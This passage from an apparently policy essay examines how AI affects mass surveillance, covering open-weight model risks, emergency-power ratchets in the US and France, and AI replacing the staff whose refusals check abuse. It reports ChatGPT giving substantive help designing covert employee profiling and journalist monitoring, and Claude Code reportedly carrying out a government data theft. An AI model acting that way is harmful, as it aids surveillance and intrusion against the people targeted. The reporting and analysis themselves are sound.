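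Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. This suggests that open models help well-staffed defenders much more than organisations that struggle to install updates.

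A few months would be too little time to prepare for a biological attack, because nobody could put filters in most of the world's buildings in even seven months. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyberattacks, so the lag in biology may be different. If it were four to eight months, then sometime between October 2026 and February 2027 open models would give as much help with known weapons as Anthropic reported in June 2026.

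### How materials limit the spread

People who can download instructions still need a laboratory. Bill Joy predicted that new technologies of destruction would not require large facilities or rare raw materials. Amodei thinks biology has moved in this direction because materials have become much easier to obtain.

Seiichi Endo, a scientist in the Aum Shinrikyo cult, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for it. He had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but according to Amodei he still lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. An AI model could now supply some of the expertise, but an attacker would still have to obtain the equipment and organisms.

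Governments can regulate physical goods even after a dangerous model has spread. A supplier can ask what an order is for and refuse to fill it, which works equally well whether the customer used a monitored chatbot or a private model. This protection is weak today, judging by how few DNA suppliers refused the 1918 influenza order in the MIT study. Governments can still fix that, though they cannot reverse the open release of a model.

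This limit mostly doesn't apply to computer attacks, since an intruder needs little more than a computer, an internet connection and some money. Such attacks are also well suited to stealing data.

### Surveillance spreads as well

Watching a society takes the resources of a state or a large company, but watching one person does not. At Dwarkesh's price, an employer could analyse the footage from 500 cameras for about $158,000 a year. A stalker could afford the few dollars it costs to have an AI agent try to identify an anonymous writer.

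Commercial chatbots will also explain how to build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes tests of the public ChatGPT website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain-language requests, or 60 per cent. It helped with only four of the 11 requests that concerned disinformation or censorship, and with 29 of the other 44, or about two-thirds.

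ChatGPT helped most readily with physical systems, such as camera networks, and with plans that combined several kinds of monitoring. In one answer, it designed a product that would secretly profile employees and estimate who was likely to resign or make a formal complaint. In another, it described a system that would monitor journalists and activists and produce a daily report recommending actions against each person. When asked about suppressing protests, it said it could not help but then described how a government might identify the organisers.

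The study shows that ChatGPT often answers such requests, but not how much the answers help. Hussain did not compare them with what a web search would provide, and nobody built the systems to see whether they worked. One person judged all the answers on a yes-or-no scale, although two AI models agreed with most of the judgements. The requests were not a representative sample. Some of the techniques also have legitimate uses, such as unlocking a phone or investigating fraud. Hussain thinks a skilled engineer would manage without the help, but a less skilled person or a state with limited technical capacity could gain a meaningful advantage.

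Small states may gain the most because they already have police and legal authority and mainly lack analysts. At the earlier estimate of 76 cents per person, reading a transcript of everything said in a year in a country of 5 million people would cost about $4 million. Obtaining the recordings would cost more, but a government that controls the telephone companies could collect many of them. Amodei notes that China exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states, so those states do not have to develop their own.

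Better open models would help these governments too, because no company could refuse them access. Many more governments may therefore gain the power to monitor a society, while their citizens still lack it.

### When attackers rob the watchers

As attack capability spreads, more people can break into the databases that concentrated surveillance creates. A system that collects information about everyone also gives thieves and foreign governments one place to find it.

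The best-known example is Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government who broke into American telephone and internet companies. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about law enforcement requests made under court orders, and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. By the end of the year, a White House official had counted nine companies among the victims.

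Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Information about those wiretaps would be especially valuable to a foreign spy service because it could reveal whom American investigators were watching. A leak from a surveillance system can therefore alert the people being watched, since a spy who found his own number in the leaked information would know to stop using the phone.

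Salt Typhoon had a state's resources, and the joint statement did not mention AI. But AI could let less skilled groups attempt similar thefts, and it would make the stolen data more useful. A thief with too many messages to read could ask a language model to list everyone who seemed to have a secret debt or affair.

AI may already have been used to break into government systems. Hussain cites a Canadian advocacy group's account of someone using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people. The tool reportedly planned and carried out most of the work, but the account is second-hand and Hussain considers the extent of AI's role unclear. Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, says suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations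 in an Asian country by mid-August.

Even a small yearly risk of theft becomes large if a database lasts for decades. As an invented example, suppose intruders have a 2 per cent chance of robbing a national archive each year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one theft is about 33 per cent. If AI tripled the yearly risk to 6 per cent, the chance over 20 years would be about 71 per cent. Better security could reduce the risk, but people cannot replace their faces or past conversations after a theft, as they can a password.

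Intruders can also misuse a system without stealing its stored data, as Israel did when it used Tehran's traffic cameras to help find Khamenei. If people wore Bostrom's tags, whoever controlled the live feed could find almost anyone at any time.

### What the asymmetry means for surveillance

The spread of open models makes mass surveillance more tempting to governments. If an attacker runs an open model privately, no AI company can report him, so a government may search everyone's messages and camera footage to find him. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for cyber risk do not appear to cover open models. Unless governments find ways to reduce the danger before an open model is released, they will have more reason to monitor people afterwards.

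The same spread does little to make such monitoring more effective. An agency may have a model several months ahead of the attacker's, but it still cannot read a conversation that never leaves his computer. False positives would also remain a problem. If AI doubled the number of future attackers in the earlier example to 600, the detector would still flag about 560 innocent people for each attacker it caught. Checks on laboratory materials might do more, because an attacker with a private model still has to obtain the materials.

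Surveillance becomes more dangerous as fewer people control it and more people are able to break into it. Citizens would have little power over the officials who ran the system, and more outsiders might be able to steal its data. A government could reduce the risk of theft by analysing footage immediately and deleting it, but people whom the software wrongly flagged would have no recording to use in their defence.

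## Whether surveillance powers recede after an emergency

Bostrom expects a frightened public to support a crash programme of surveillance after a disaster. The government could promise to stop watching everyone once the danger had passed, and earlier emergencies give some idea of whether it would keep that promise.

### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs studied how the American federal government grew from the late 19th century onwards. It expanded sharply during the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank but kept more authority than it would have had without the crisis, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet.

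Some of that authority remained in law, and a later president used it. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country.

Higgs thought crises change beliefs as well as institutions. People get used to a power after living with it for several years, and a court that has approved it once has a precedent for approving it again. An emergency also creates agencies and suppliers whose jobs and profits depend on the power.

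In counterterrorism, fear of blame may be the strongest mechanism keeping emergency powers in place. An official who ends a useless programme gets little credit, but if an attack follows, even by coincidence, people will ask why she ended it. When an American surveillance law was about to expire in June 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the Democrats and said he prayed there would be no "serious calamity" in the next few weeks (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, did not consider the lapse a horrific risk, but still called it "irresponsible to accept any risk in this area" when Congress could reduce the risk to zero (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). By that standard, no surveillance power could ever end, because ending one always carries some risk.

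### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that nobody has found a convincing mechanism for the ratchet. If inertia protects whatever exists, it should also have protected the liberties people had before the emergency. Judges who allow a measure in wartime can later say that only the war justified it. Voters can favor liberty again once they are no longer afraid.

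Posner and Vermeule can also cite many cases in which emergency powers receded. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, expired in 1801. Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, did not outlast the Civil War and its aftermath. Congress apologised in 1988 for the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and paid compensation to survivors. If every crisis had permanently increased repression, Americans would now be much less free than they were in 1800. Posner and Vermeule add that a power may survive an emergency because it turned out to be useful.

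Officials risk more blame by ending a surveillance power than by keeping it, which gives them some reason to keep it after an emergency. Politicians can also win votes by attacking an unpopular power, but only if voters know about it. The government could not hide the internment of about 120,000 people, but it can collect telephone records for years without callers noticing. The fact that visible powers recede is therefore weak evidence that secret ones do.

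### Telephone records in the United States

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court for "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two, including Section 215, for a limited period.

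The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted Section 215 of the Patriot Act as a legal basis for the programme, on the theory that all call records were relevant because some of them might be. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The agencies had offered members classified briefings, but many members and almost all voters did not know that the section was being used to collect records in bulk.

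In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Act in the House, said Congress had never meant to allow such collection. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise it, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. From November 2015 the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each number or other search term.

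The NSA still received more than 534 million call records under the narrower programme in 2017. The orders covered only 40 targets, but the agency could also obtain the records of people in contact with them. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the programme, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive and it could not separate them from the rest. It stopped using the programme by early 2019. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress that August to make the authority permanent.

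Congress let Section 215 lapse on 15 March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal. The FBI went back to a narrower law from before 2001, although it could still use Section 215 for investigations that had already begun. This substantial contraction supports Posner and Vermeule. But the bulk collection lasted 14 years, and the public did not know about it for the first 12. The programme had not directly helped to stop any attack, so its usefulness cannot explain why it lasted so long.

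### Section 702 in 2026

Disclosure led Congress to restrict one secret programme but to legalise another through Section 702, which covers the messages of foreigners abroad. After September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. The New York Times revealed this in 2005, and Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to put key parts of the programme into law, as WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports.

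Congress renewed Section 702 every time it was due to expire until 2026. In April it extended the deadline by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and then by about six more weeks. The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew the law until 2029, with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate declined by 47 votes to 52 to take up the bill. A last short extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

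Concern for privacy was only part of the reason. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the housing finance agency and had no known experience in national security. Democrats refused to support an extension while he was due to take over. They used the bargaining power that the expiry date gave them mainly to oppose his appointment.

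The lapse has also changed little in practice. A court approves the collection for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term even after a lapse. The court last approved it in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to a Brennan Center calculation cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company that refuses to hand over data risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, who later became director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection.

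After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Clayton, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains that the next Congress would probably demand a warrant before officials searched the data for information about Americans. Himes also wanted the outgoing Republican majority to hurry, warning that early 2027 would bring "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

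*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. Members could then reject the surveillance only by rejecting the whole bill, and would have no separate vote on requiring a warrant. More than 25 civil society groups objected. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

One part of the surveillance did shrink before the lapse. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising again in 2025. Congress wrote stricter approval procedures into law in 2024. But the count may be incomplete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites media reports of an unpublished court ruling that reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans'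 messages without logging this as a search. If so, part of the apparent decline could reflect a change in what officials recorded.

### France from emergency powers to algorithmic video

On 13 November 2015 terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. Officials could then order searches of homes and confine people to their houses without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks they had confined at least 24 climate activists before a United Nations summit. On 14 July 2016 Hollande said the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency again.

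France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a new law had just made weaker versions of four emergency powers part of ordinary law. Under it, officials needed a judge's approval to search a home, and they could confine a terrorism suspect to his town but not to his house. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones. All four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament postponed that date and then, in July 2021, made them permanent.

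France introduced its trial of algorithmic video analysis for the Paris Olympics, not in response to an attack. A law of May 2023 let software monitor camera feeds at sporting and cultural events for listed situations, such as an abandoned object or a crowd movement. The law prohibited facial recognition and required a human operator to decide how to respond to each alert. The trial was due to end in March 2025, about six months after the Games.

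Parliament first tried to extend the trial in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027 in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, even though that is about two years before those Games.

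In August 2026 another law, RIPOST, extended the trial to the end of 2030 and opened it to buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites, according to Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*. Socialist deputies had proposed ending the trial in 2027, in a sub-amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The Constitutional Council left the extension in place but limited each authorisation at a permanently threatened site to three months. Officials can renew these authorisations, so one site could receive about 17 in a row before the trial ends.

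The results do not explain this growth. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* says the official evaluation of the Olympic trial was mixed, and that one member of the parliamentary inquiry into the Games' security could cite only one case in which the software had helped, when it found a lost mushroom picker. The Paris police chief, Patrice Faure, conceded "mixed results" but argued that the software needs more data to improve, according to Public Sénat's *L'IA, j'y crois beaucoup*. He wants it to detect illegal street stunt-riding and crowd movements at demonstrations, neither of which was a proposed purpose of the Olympic trial.

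His reply is reasonable for software that learns from experience. But if poor and good results are both reasons to continue, the trial cannot lead to a decision to stop.

### Powers that governments gave up

The most thorough reversal in the United States took place in the 1970s. In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent its files to newspapers, exposing a secret programme to disrupt political groups. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported on abuses by several agencies. The attorney general then restricted the FBI's domestic investigations, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress required court orders for national security wiretaps inside the country. The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. Later attorneys general loosened the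 rules, particularly after 2001, so the reversal lasted about a generation.

Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and wartime security, and kept them after the war. By 1950 about 39 government agencies were using the register. That December Clarence Willcock, a motorist, refused to show his card to a policeman. The judges who heard his appeal upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law to demand the card, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

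After the attacks of 2001, the British government planned an identity card linked to a national database, and Parliament approved it in 2006. Only about 15,000 people had cards when a coalition that opposed them took office in 2010. The coalition repealed the law within months and had the database's hard drives shredded. This did not stop a later government from announcing a digital identity scheme in September 2025.

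Many pandemic contact-tracing apps also shut down. The apps for England and Wales and for Germany, which both closed in 2023, kept records of encounters on users' phones and deleted them after about two weeks, so there was no central archive for another agency to claim. Singapore's system was more centralised. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could obtain its data for criminal investigations, although ministers had said it was only for tracing contacts. Parliament then restricted police access to investigations of serious crimes. When the scheme closed, officials deleted the data except for records used in a murder case.

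In each of these reversals, people could see the power or had learned of it through a leak. Opponents could also gain something by ending it, such as votes for a party that had campaigned against identity cards. Most of the programmes had not yet become part of an agency's daily work. The FBI's was the exception, and it took burglary, a congressional investigation and a president's resignation over Watergate to restrain it. Section 702 is also part of agencies' daily work, because they use it for most of the president's intelligence briefings.

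A similar reversal may be starting in American towns. In November 2026 voters in several cities chose to remove Flock's number-plate cameras or require public approval before their city could install them. People can see these cameras on their own streets, and a city can cancel a contract without waiting for Congress. The votes do not affect data that federal agencies buy from brokers.

### How long public support lasts

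Americans became more willing to give up liberties after September 2001, but part of that shift faded within a few years. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 adults by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002, and 45 per cent agreed that people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Those who felt more threatened were more willing to give them up, though this effect was weaker among people who distrusted the government.

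Within a week of the attacks, the Pew Research Center polled about 1,200 adults, and 55 per cent thought it would be necessary to give up some liberties. In August 2011, 40 per cent of about 1,500 adults thought so. Support for a compulsory national identity card fell from 70 to 57 per cent over the same ten years. In both polls a large majority opposed government monitoring of their own calls and emails.

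In Harris polls of about 1,000 adults, support for expanded monitoring of mobile phones and email fell from 54 per cent in September 2001 to below 40 per cent in 2004. Support for more cameras in public places stayed at about 60 per cent. People may mind cameras in the street less than having their messages read, or they may have got used to cameras.

Opinion can also change back. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Pew found that 47 per cent of Americans thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35 per cent thought they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the figures were 28 and 56 per cent. Each poll questioned different people, so the results don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The answers also depend on how the question is worded.

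These polls fit Posner and Vermeule's claim that frightened voters calm down. But Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent in 2006, after support for monitoring had fallen, so calmer voters are not enough to make surveillance powers recede. A legislature that waits two or three years before deciding on permanent powers will probably face a less frightened public, unless another attack has just happened.

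### What AI changes

The cost of emergency measures used to help end them, because a government saves a great deal after a war by sending soldiers and censors home. Software that analyses existing footage might cost too little to be worth cutting. Fewer employees would depend on such a programme for their jobs, which weakens one reason emergency powers persist, but its suppliers would still want to renew their contracts.

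AI also gives old data new uses. Cannes planned a test in January 2026 in which operators would search up to 400 hours of recordings from the previous 30 days by typing a description of a car or a person's clothing. Montecarlonews' *Cannes sperimenta l'intelligenza artificiale per velocizzare le indagini video* (2026) reports that the city has 1,021 cameras and wanted to answer investigators' requests faster. The tool would make people's clothes and movements searchable after ordinary cameras had recorded them.

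It is unclear whether French law permits such searches. Montecarlonews says that the law bans live AI analysis in public places and that the test complied because it used only recordings. Clubic says almost the opposite, that the Olympic law allows software to detect listed events live but not to search recordings for suspects. Officials can exploit such confusion before lawmakers update the law. French police used the video analysis software Briefcam outside the law from 2015 to 2023.

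Changing what older surveillance software looked for took time. Engineers who had trained a program to find abandoned bags needed new examples before it could recognise stunt-riding, which is why Faure asked for more data. A vision-language model may need only a new text prompt. An operator who had been searching for people carrying weapons could search for people carrying a certain party's placards, with the same cameras and under the same contract. A legal list of permitted searches still matters, but the work of retraining no longer slows down anyone who wants to go beyond it.

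Even facial recognition, which is now banned, could become a feature that officials switch on once the law allows it. In Jusquiame's investigation *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2026), a speaker says that software tested by Toulouse would be technically ready to find a person from a photograph as he passed a street camera, if the law allowed this in terrorism or other extreme cases. After an attack, Parliament would need only to change the law, and the new power could start within days. It would be harder to argue that the power should wait until the fear had passed.

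American campaigners made a similar argument about Section 702 in a November 2026 letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. They said reform is more urgent because AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. Data already collected under Section 702 would stay in government databases for years even if Congress never restored the law. A better AI model could find things in that data that analysts missed when it first arrived.

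### New powers in 2026

RIPOST expanded other surveillance powers as well as extending the video trial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says the law lets the authorities keep number-plate data for a year, consult past journeys outside a judicial investigation, and use algorithms to analyse them for the intelligence services. The group campaigns against these measures, but the interior minister also listed greater use of number-plate readers, drones and algorithmic video among the law's benefits. In urgent cases, officials can now authorise a police drone immediately and put the decision in writing within an hour.

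The government presented this law as a response to illegal raves, stunt-riding, misuse of fireworks and other public disorder, and no single attack produced it. It resembles Bostrom's adoption by drift more than adoption by shock, and it counts against any account in which surveillance grows mainly during emergencies. Algorithmic video surveillance has spread from sporting events to permanent sites with no emergency whose end could prompt a rollback.

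The response to AI incidents has so far been more limited. Canada's Bill C-34, which followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would not give the state a general power to search everyone's messages. But it leaves so much to later regulations that a future government could widen the duties of chatbot companies after another attack without passing a new law.

### Expiry dates and deletion

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It gives critics an advantage, because supporters have to win a vote to keep the power. These examples show how such clauses have worked:

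| Power | First expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act, passed in 1974 after the Birmingham pub bombings | 1975 | Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| Sixteen Patriot Act provisions | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; Section 215 lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Congress renewed it until June 2026; collection can continue until March 2027 |
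| Four French emergency powers | End of 2020 | Parliament made them permanent in 2021 |
| French algorithmic video trial | March 2025 | Parliament revived it and extended it to the end of 2030 |
| Temporary powers in the UK Coronavirus Act | March 2022 | Most expired on time or earlier |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often surveillance powers recede. They suggest that an expiry date works best when everyone can see that the emergency has ended. Infections fell and people returned to work, but the threat of terrorism has no such visible end. The danger that someone will use AI to make a pathogen would also have no obvious end, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

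An expiry date can be useful even when the legislature renews the power. The 2015 deadline for Section 215 forced Congress to act on Snowden's disclosures, and the deadlines for Section 702 led to tighter rules on FBI searches. The Section 215 votes in 2010 and 2011 achieved much less, because few people knew about the telephone programme. A better clause would require an independent body to publish a report on what the power had achieved, several months before the vote. It would also require a separate vote, so that nobody could attach the renewal to a defence bill, and would end any collection on the same date as the law. A future legislature could repeal these conditions, but it would have to do so openly.

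When a surveillance power expires, the state can still hold the information it has already collected. Duties to delete that information have a better record than sunset clauses when the law is precise and somebody checks compliance. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. Parliament then changed the law, and the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles by 2013. Intelligence agencies can also delete very large collections, as the NSA did with its call records in 2018, although it did so because the records were contaminated.

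AI makes deletion harder to define. A police force could obey a rule to delete video after 30 days but keep a model's written notes on who met whom, which preserve most of what made the video useful. The same problem arises with lists of suspects compiled from the notes, or with a new model trained on the footage. A deletion duty for an AI system would have to cover these products too, and the agency would need to record where each one came from so that an inspector could check that it had been deleted.

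## Whether AI removes the checks on abuse

Expiry dates and deletion rules work only if officials obey them, or if somebody reveals that they have not. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's telephone programme, worked for one of the agency's contractors. Surveillance has always needed many such workers, any of whom could refuse an order, leak it, do the work badly or change sides. If AI does their work, a government needs fewer people who could do any of these things.

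### What the Stasi needed from people

The Stasi had a huge staff, which few governments could afford, and it could never fully control the people it relied on. An informer who wanted to stop could tell his friends that he was informing, which left him of little use to the Stasi. In January 1979 Werner Stiller, an officer in its foreign intelligence branch, fled to West Berlin with secret files that exposed agents in the West. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer on duty at a Berlin border crossing, could not get clear orders about the crowd in front of him and opened the gate himself.

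But the Stasi also shows how weak this check can be. It found enough willing people for almost 40 years, and in 1981 East Germany executed another officer, Werner Teske, for planning to defect. Jäger opened the gate when the government was already losing control. Replacing human informers with software would remove people who might leak, but also people who might denounce or lie about a neighbour out of jealousy or to win a favour.

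The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will leak it. Suppose an illegal operation needs 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. If AI cuts the staff to ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. This calculation overstates how much a large staff protects the public, because officials do not decide independently. Fear or shared loyalty can keep a whole office silent.

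### When AI does the work

Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. He worries that democratic governments might also get around the safeguards that normally keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens, because AI tools need so few operators. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

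In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Its leaders could then open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, and no agent would leak the plan or disobey. This would not require robots or superhuman intelligence, because the government already has the power to enforce the results. Barak thinks current models may already be nearly able to do much of the agency's work.

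Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, but that might not be enough. In Barak's example, each agent would receive an order to audit one person, and the order might look proper. A human auditor who reads the news might notice that everyone on her list had criticised the president, but a model that starts each task without knowing about the others could not see the pattern.

Some human officials will refuse an order that others accept, and a government cannot easily find out in advance which ones. But copies of an AI model share the same training, so if one refuses, the rest probably will too. A government could then overcome all these refusals at once by retraining the model or switching to one that obeys.

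AI could make it easier for an officer to use surveillance for private ends, for a government to pursue its opponents, and for a regime to make itself almost impossible to remove. It could also help detect private misuse, because the officer's employer usually wants to catch him. It could reveal political misuse too, but only if someone outside the government can see the records. AI helps least once a regime is almost impossible to remove, because nobody may be able to act on what it reveals.

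### Officers who look up people they know

The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's number-plate cameras 164 times to track a former girlfriend. An officer in Kechi, another Kansas town, used Flock cameras to follow his estranged wife. These cases don't show how common such misuse is, because they include only officers who were caught.

Police who search Flock's data have to enter a reason. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that investigations found many of these reasons too vague for a useful audit, and that Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. The businesses and homeowners' associations that buy the cameras own the data they collect, but get no legal or ethical training in its use. Informal sharing with local police also lets federal agencies get around state limits.

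It can be hard to tell misuse from police work. The same paper cites a 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The search included cameras in states where abortion was legal, but the sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

Language models could make private misuse easier, because an officer who once had to ask an analyst for help, and perhaps explain why, could type the request himself. But software could also check every search. It could compare the stated reason with the case file, or detect that an officer had looked up one car dozens of times and that its owner used to live at his address.

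Suppose one search in 1,000 is improper, and the software flags 90 per cent of improper searches and 1 per cent of proper ones. In a million searches, it would flag 900 improper ones and about 10,000 proper ones, or about 11 false alarms for each real case. The detector in the earlier example, which screened a whole population for attackers, flagged about 1,100 innocent people for each attacker. A false alarm about a search also does much less harm, because a supervisor only has to ask the officer to explain it.

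### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on the use of AI against political opposition comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether local police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether it then reduces unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of police contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, was one standard deviation higher, police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies.)

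Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as a change in the local economy. The researchers therefore predicted unrest from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather can affect whether people protest but is unlikely to affect police purchases in other ways. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

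The researchers used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures where police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so it is unlikely that the police purchases mattered only because these prefectures were richer or more modern.

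Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people repression requires, although these forces still employed many officers. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, and such contracts tripled its chance of starting to export.

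Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. They measured unrest through news reports, and China controls its press. They give reasons to think censors mostly allow reports of local unrest, but if surveillance also discouraged people from talking to reporters, part of the apparent fall in unrest would reflect less reporting.

### Surveillance and political prisoners

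Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator doesn't know who his most determined opponents are because people hide their opposition when they fear punishment. He therefore has to keep more moderate opponents content by spending on things that benefit everyone, such as welfare. If surveillance can identify the determined opponents, he can imprison them and spend less on everyone else.

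Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance system that reached Chinese counties at different times. He used difference-in-differences. If spending rose by 20 per cent in counties with the system and by 10 per cent in those without it, he would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the system. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the system, and their earlier trends were similar.

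Counties with a completed Golden Shield system spent roughly 4 to 12 per cent more on public security than they would have without it, depending on the estimation method. Their welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly. In a later phase, the government built networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. The number of political prisoners there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, which is nearly a doubling because the average was only 0.13.

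These results concern digital surveillance in general more than modern AI, because the first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks at places such as hotels and stations, and keyword searches of the internet. The difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system, but he could not test either explanation.

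In one of Xu's examples, the system alerted local police when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, and the police sent officers to stop the journey. The system removed the need for an informant, but officers still had to make the stop and could have refused.

Other research on surveillance and protest has produced inconsistent results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, argues that this is partly because researchers have grouped different technologies together. Visible cameras make people more cautious, while algorithms identify particular people so that officials can intervene. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. If both papers are right, surveillance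 may deter people less over time but still help a government find the people it wants.

Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro, lets passengers pay with their faces. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by 2022 the police had also used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before said officers arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had been planned.

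### A regime that nobody can remove

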